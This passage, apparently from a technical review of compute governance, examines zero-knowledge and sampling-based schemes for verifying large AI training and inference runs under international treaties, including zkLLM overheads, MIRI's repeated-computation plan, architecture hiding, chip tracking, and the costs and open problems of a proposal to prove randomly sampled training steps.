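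Further gains are hard to predict because no single step takes up most of the proving time. In zkLLM, up to 44% of that time is spent recomputing the model's intermediate values in field arithmetic, so removing this step entirely would make the proof at most 1.8 times faster. In VeriLoRA, opening commitments takes 47% of the time for short inputs but 26% for long ones. One GPU system described by Xia and colleagues made sumcheck eight times faster, but the complete proof became only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Xia and colleagues also made four changes to zkLLM's software. Some helped and others hurt, and the total time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

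Special-purpose chips may help more. Some designs are reportedly over 1,000 times as fast as ordinary processors, but provers for large language models already run on GPUs, so they would gain less. Of the 20 hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three were tested on neural networks, all image classifiers. Memory is also a limit, and faster arithmetic doesn't remove it.

Another approach is to run the model itself in integer arithmetic that suits the proof system, so that the prover doesn't have to recompute everything. Attestable's system works directly with 8-bit integers. Xia and colleagues consider it an open question whether training would stay accurate in such formats.

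### MIRI's plan A and plan B

Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B", for use if they mature. Plan A is to repeat samples of the computation in isolation. Simple devices on the data centre's network hash the traffic entering and leaving groups of AI servers. The inspecting state receives only the hashes and later picks some at random to check. The developer then feeds the matching data into an isolated facility inside its own data centre, where at least three small clusters repeat the computation. The developer, the inspectors and a third party each trust one of them. A result leaves the facility only if all the clusters produce it.

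This design needs no chip that everyone trusts, and Cankaya thinks existing components could provide most of it. Verification should cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The main danger is that clusters controlled by foreign inspectors would handle model weights and customer data, and leaking even a few bits could matter. Plan B would remove this danger because the developer would hand over proofs instead.

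Cankaya argues that sampling already makes proofs useful for inference. At 803 seconds per proof, 100 GPUs out of a fleet of 200,000 can produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If a share p of all requests broke the rules, n randomly chosen requests would all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For 10,800 requests, this falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.028%, so a day without failures would show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

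These numbers apply to 13-billion-parameter models. Cankaya expects a proof for a model 100 times larger to need only ten times as much computation, but that estimate is extrapolated from how zkLLM's computation grew in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Training also raises a difficulty that inference does not. In a million-step run, 0.028% is 280 steps, and a developer needs only one unproven step to swap in different weights.

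Another obstacle is rounding, which can make the sum of floating-point numbers depend on the order in which they are added. To exactly match a GPU's results, a proof would have to reproduce the chip's order of addition. Cankaya has done this in ordinary software for a 4-billion-parameter model, but describes doing it inside a zero-knowledge proof as an open problem.

### Hiding the architecture

Baker and colleagues also object that the proof systems they reviewed reveal the model's architecture. The circuit follows the network's structure, so a verifier who knows the circuit also learns details such as the number of layers and attention heads. A state that fears losing its lead in AI could refuse for this reason alone.

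Newer proof systems can hide these details. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) treats a network as a graph of matrix operations. The prover starts with a claim about the network's output and works back through the graph, reducing that claim to claims about the inputs. A verifier who followed these steps would see the graph, so the prover makes a second proof that it carried them out correctly and hands over only that proof.

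For M operations on n × n matrices, the prover's work grows in proportion to M × n², and the proof's length grows only with the logarithm of M × n. Doubling n quadruples the prover's work, whereas ordinary matrix multiplication takes eight times as many operations. This suggests that hiding the architecture need not make large models impractical to prove, although growth rates alone don't show how long a proof would take. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026) continue this work in *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, aiming to avoid the large memory demands of general-purpose circuits.

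The secrecy objection is therefore weaker than it was in early 2025. But if the architecture is hidden, inspectors for a compute treaty could not work out the FLOP total from a public specification, so the developer would also have to prove that the hidden specification stays under the limit.

### Chips outside the declared run

Both proofs and transcripts cover only the computation that a developer chooses to present. A developer could give a valid proof that it trained one model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP while training a much larger one in another building, or it could continue training the first model after the proof ends. Inspectors therefore also need to know what the other chips were doing, and reducing the computation needed for proofs would not change that.

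Shavit proposes tracking AI chips from the factory to their owners and recording them in an international directory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make sufficiently advanced chips, so counting new ones is feasible. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and governments may be unable to find some of them. Baker and colleagues add that chips are easier to account for than data or algorithms, because they are specialised and large collections need a lot of space and power.

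Inspectors would also have to check how owners use known chips, for example by comparing a data centre's power use with its declared work. At full speed, 10,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in about 12 days, so inspectors who failed to account for even 5% of such a cluster's time over a year could miss a run of that size.

Some agreements could be verified without any evidence about training. Baker and colleagues point out that if a treaty only capped the total computing power each country may own, inspectors would just need declarations of ownership and a way to find hidden clusters.

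## The proposal to prove random samples of a frontier run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a developer needs to prove only the parts of a training run that an auditor picks at random. In the design they published in June 2026, the developer trains on ordinary AI chips, commits to intermediate results along the way, and proves the selected parts later. They attribute the computational overhead of earlier systems to proving every operation and to first converting the model to fixed-point arithmetic.

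Balan and colleagues describe two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that also prove randomly chosen training iterations. The newer design adds a check of the chips' own floating-point results and an independent record of the traffic between the chips.

The proposal is still a blueprint, with cost estimates and a list of 13 open problems. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Its main example is Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters.

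### Recording the run

Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the data set, the initial weights and a specification of the training procedure. The specification lists every operation in a training step, the number formats, the order of additions and the random seeds. The auditor sees only the specification's hash, which hides the architecture apart from the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

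Training must then be repeatable to the last bit, because the developer will later recompute parts of it and the results have to match the commitments. Chips normally add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In the paper's test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, fixing the order slowed training by 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for sequences of 8,192.

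At every step, the chips compute Merkle roots for six arrays of values in each layer, including the layer's input and output. The developer adds these roots to a hash chain. Each entry in the chain depends on the one before, so the developer can't alter or reorder the roots later.

A developer could still invent a consistent set of values for a run that never took place. To prevent this, a device on the cables between servers independently hashes the traffic. Because training is repeatable, the developer can later recompute the messages and prove that they match the device's record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer a passive device that the auditor owns. Programmable network cards already in the data centre could serve this purpose sooner, but the auditor would have to trust their firmware and supply chain.

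The device requires both sides to trust a piece of hardware, which zero-knowledge proofs were supposed to avoid. It reads secret traffic and uses a secret key to stop the auditor from testing guesses about that traffic against the hashes. The paper assumes that the key stays safe and does not solve the problem of a developer colluding with the device. Both of Cankaya's plans rely on similar devices.

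### Proving a sampled step

The audit works as follows.

1. Before training, the auditor commits to a secret random number.
2. When the developer's record is complete, the auditor signs its last entry and reveals the number. The number determines which steps, layers and entries to check, so the developer could not have known them during training.
3. The developer reloads the weights for each chosen step and reruns the computation on ordinary GPUs.
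4. The developer feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which proves that a program ran correctly on secret inputs. The program checks that the values match the Merkle roots and the network record, and that each sampled result follows from its inputs.
5. The auditor checks the resulting proof, which is about 200 KB.

The developer needs the old weights for step 3. Each copy takes 810 GB, so keeping the weights from the last 100 training steps takes 81 TB, and keeping them from every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81,000 TB. The developer could instead save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them. Another option is to audit the run in short windows and delete old weights after each audit, but the paper does not work out the soundness of that version.

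The zkVM has special circuits for floating-point operations. They split each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, which are all whole numbers, and check that the result obeys the chip's rounding rules. This lets the proof system calculate in a finite field and still prove the floating-point result that the chip computed. One multiplication and one addition together take about 90 constraints, the elementary equations that a proof must satisfy.

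In exact arithmetic, a verifier can check a matrix multiplication C = AB by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than recomputing AB. In floating point, the two calculations round differently, so even a correct C can fail the check. The design therefore calls for recomputing randomly chosen entries of C, using the same order of operations as the chip.

A version of sumcheck that tolerates rounding might eventually restore the shortcut. *Sum-Check Protocol for Approximate Computations* (Bitan, Destefano and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the verifier accepts values that agree within a set tolerance, but it needs very high precision. In the paper's example, which multiplies two lists of about a billion numbers pairwise and adds up the results, a false total has to be off by about 2^111 times the tolerance before the verifier is guaranteed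 at least a 50% chance of catching it. The calculation therefore needs about 111 extra bits of precision, while the 32-bit format on AI chips keeps only 24 significant bits. The paper also leaves open how to chain the method through the layers of a computation and how to combine it with commitments.

The developer produces a "genesis proof" before the main run. The auditor picks random items from the committed data set, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves that step. This shows that the hardware can carry out the committed procedure from the committed weights. It doesn't show where those weights came from, so a developer could train in secret for months and present the result as the initial weights of a new run. Shavit suggested generating the initial weights from a known random number generator, which would prevent this, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave such a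 check for a future version.

### What the samples can miss

If a share f of an array's entries is wrong, k random samples will miss every wrong entry with probability (1 − f)^k, the same rule as for sampled inference requests. The design uses 4,605 samples for most arrays.

| Share of entries wrong | Chance of missing them with 4,605 samples | Samples needed to cut that chance to 10^−20 |
|---|---|---|
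| 1% | about 10^−20 | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 46,000 |
| 0.01% | 63% | about 460,000 |

These figures are for a single array. If 0.01% of the entries were wrong in each of ten sampled arrays, the chance of missing them all would fall to about 1%. A cheating developer would therefore do better to concentrate its changes in a few places. Checking later values would not reveal the changes, because those values follow correctly from the altered ones. The paper leaves open how small a change could still be useful to the developer.

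Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their approach to the PCP theorem, a result in computer science that lets a verifier check a proof by reading a few random places in it. But the theorem applies to proofs written in a redundant form, in which any false statement causes errors in many places. The Merkle roots in their proposal are computed from raw training values, which lack that redundancy.

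Sampling steps has the same weakness. If 1% of steps are bad, 1,000 sampled steps have about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing them all. But one bad step is enough to swap in different weights, and in a run of 100,000 steps, 1,000 samples have only a 1% chance of including it. The auditor would need 50,000 samples for a 50% chance. The authors acknowledge this and call the guarantee "detection-grade".

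Repeating the whole run, as in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, would reveal the swap, and a binary search through Merkle trees would locate it. But this would require a second training run and give up secrecy.

### Counting the FLOP

The developer can also commit in advance to a limit on training compute. Each step proof adds that step's FLOP to a running total and shows that the total is still under the limit. In a dense model with a fixed batch size, every step adds the same amount, so the total is the declared number of steps times the FLOP per step. The auditor therefore has to check separately that the declared number of steps is correct.

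If the developer secretly uses a larger model, its weights have a different shape from the one declared, so their Merkle tree doesn't fit the specification. If the developer runs extra steps, the network device counts more exchanges than were declared. If the developer trains on *a* times as much data as it committed to, *Q* random checks of the inputs reveal this with probability 1 − *a*^(−*Q*). Two checks give a 99% chance of catching a tenfold increase, but a 10% increase takes 49 checks to catch with the same probability.

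The paper estimates that these checks would cost only $15,000–25,000 in total. They work when the extra computation is part of the recorded run, but they don't detect a secretly trained set of initial weights and would probably miss a single swap during the run. In both cases, most of the computation could happen on chips the auditor isn't watching.

### What it would cost

The estimates below are for a $100 million training run of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

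| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable training | $1.6–8.2 million | Test on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Merkle roots during training | $0.5–1.5 million | Projection for optimised software |
| Genesis proof | About $1,000 | Calculation for a small batch |
| Proofs of samples | About $326,000 | Calculation for the mix of checks described below |
| Total | About $2–10 million | 2–10% of the training budget |

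The figure for the Merkle roots may be too low. It covers the six arrays per layer but not the weights and gradients, although the step proofs need roots for those too. It also assumes that a GPU can hash 80–120 GB per second while training. The hash function, Poseidon, is easy to check inside a proof but slow to compute outside one, and the paper reports that network processors hash less than 1 GB per second with it.

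The measured overheads of related systems are somewhat higher. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate values and reruns samples on trusted hardware, with an overhead of 11–36%. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and reruns randomly chosen steps. This made training a 2-billion-parameter model take up to 19% longer. Instead of zero-knowledge proofs, the practical version uses an obfuscated program that the developer supposedly can't alter or imitate.

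The $326,000 for sampled proofs covers a much weaker audit than the 1,000 sampled steps in the security analysis. It includes only 10 proofs of full steps, which would miss tampering in 1% of steps about 90% of the time. It also includes 10,000 checks of single operations. About 100 of these would fall on tampered steps, but each step has about 2,600 matrix multiplications, so the checks would probably miss an error confined to one multiplication per tampered step. Proving 1,000 full steps at $14,000 each would cost $14 million and raise the total overhead to about 16–24%.

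Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as "roughly five orders of magnitude" below the 500,000-fold estimate from Baker and colleagues. The two figures measure different things. The earlier estimate is the overhead of proving an entire computation, while the new figure covers preparing for an audit and then proving a few samples.

A fairer measure is the cost of proving a piece of training divided by the cost of running it. The paper's figure for a full step assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens. If a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 15.6 trillion tokens, costs $100 million, training on 2,048 tokens costs about 1.3 cents. Proving it costs $14,000, about a million times as much, even though the proof checks only some of the entries. By this measure, the new proofs are no cheaper than Baker and colleagues assumed, and the design saves money by leaving nearly all of the run unproven.

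The small batch also means that a "full step" covers very little of a real training step. A run of 15.6 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps averages about 156 million tokens per step, or 76,000 batches of this size. The auditor would also have to choose which of those batches to check, and could miss tampering in the rest. The estimate does not include proving that the developer correctly combined the gradients from all the batches.

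### Problems still to solve

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Three open problems matter most for that schedule: making the attention calculation repeatable with little overhead, matching network traffic to the values inside the model, and proving backpropagation.

The proposal identifies backpropagation as the greatest risk and states that nobody has proved it in zero knowledge for a model with a million or more parameters. This is wrong as stated, because Kaizen, from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, had already done so for a network with 10 million parameters. The proposal does not cite Kaizen. It does cite zkDL, and even describes it as covering training for models with tens of millions of parameters.

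The proposal also includes a narrower claim, that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating point. Kaizen and zkDL don't contradict this, since both used fixed-point arithmetic and neither was tested on a language model. They do show that the backward pass itself can be proved, but combining it with exact floating-point rounding at a useful scale remains untested.

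Repeatability is harder to achieve on large clusters than in the eight-chip test. Developers often split each matrix multiplication across the chips in a server, a method called tensor parallelism, and the chips then add up their partial results. For large arrays, the settings that make this addition repeatable cut its bandwidth by 64–89%. The paper suggests that this could add 6–10% to the time per step, but that the chips might avoid most of this delay by doing other calculations while they wait. The 2–10% estimate doesn't include this delay. The network device also can't monitor the traffic between these chips, because it never leaves the server.

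Hardware faults are another difficulty. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, and the paper estimates 100 to 1,000 such faults in a run of this size. A flipped bit changes the Merkle root, so a correct rerun no longer matches the record. If the faults were spread over 100,000 steps, a sample of 1,000 steps would include between one and ten with a fault. An honest developer could therefore fail an audit. Faults this common could also give a dishonest developer an excuse for changes it made deliberately.

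The design also leaves out much of how developers now train frontier models. Mixture-of-experts models, such as Kimi K2, send each token through only a few parts of the network, so the developer would also have to commit to and prove those routing choices. In reinforcement learning, the model generates some of its own training data, and the developer would have to prove that the committed model produced it. The proposal treats both as extensions to the basic protocol and suggests starting with reinforcement learning tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as writing code that must pass tests.

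Xia and colleagues (November 2026) treat the proposal as a research agenda and cite it under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*. They know of no published design that commits to a model's values as they pass through the network. One of the proposal's authors has since obtained a grant for further work on the theory through the funding website Manifund. According to the application, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (Manifund, 2026), the most likely failure is that no protocol turns out to be both secure and efficient enough to use.
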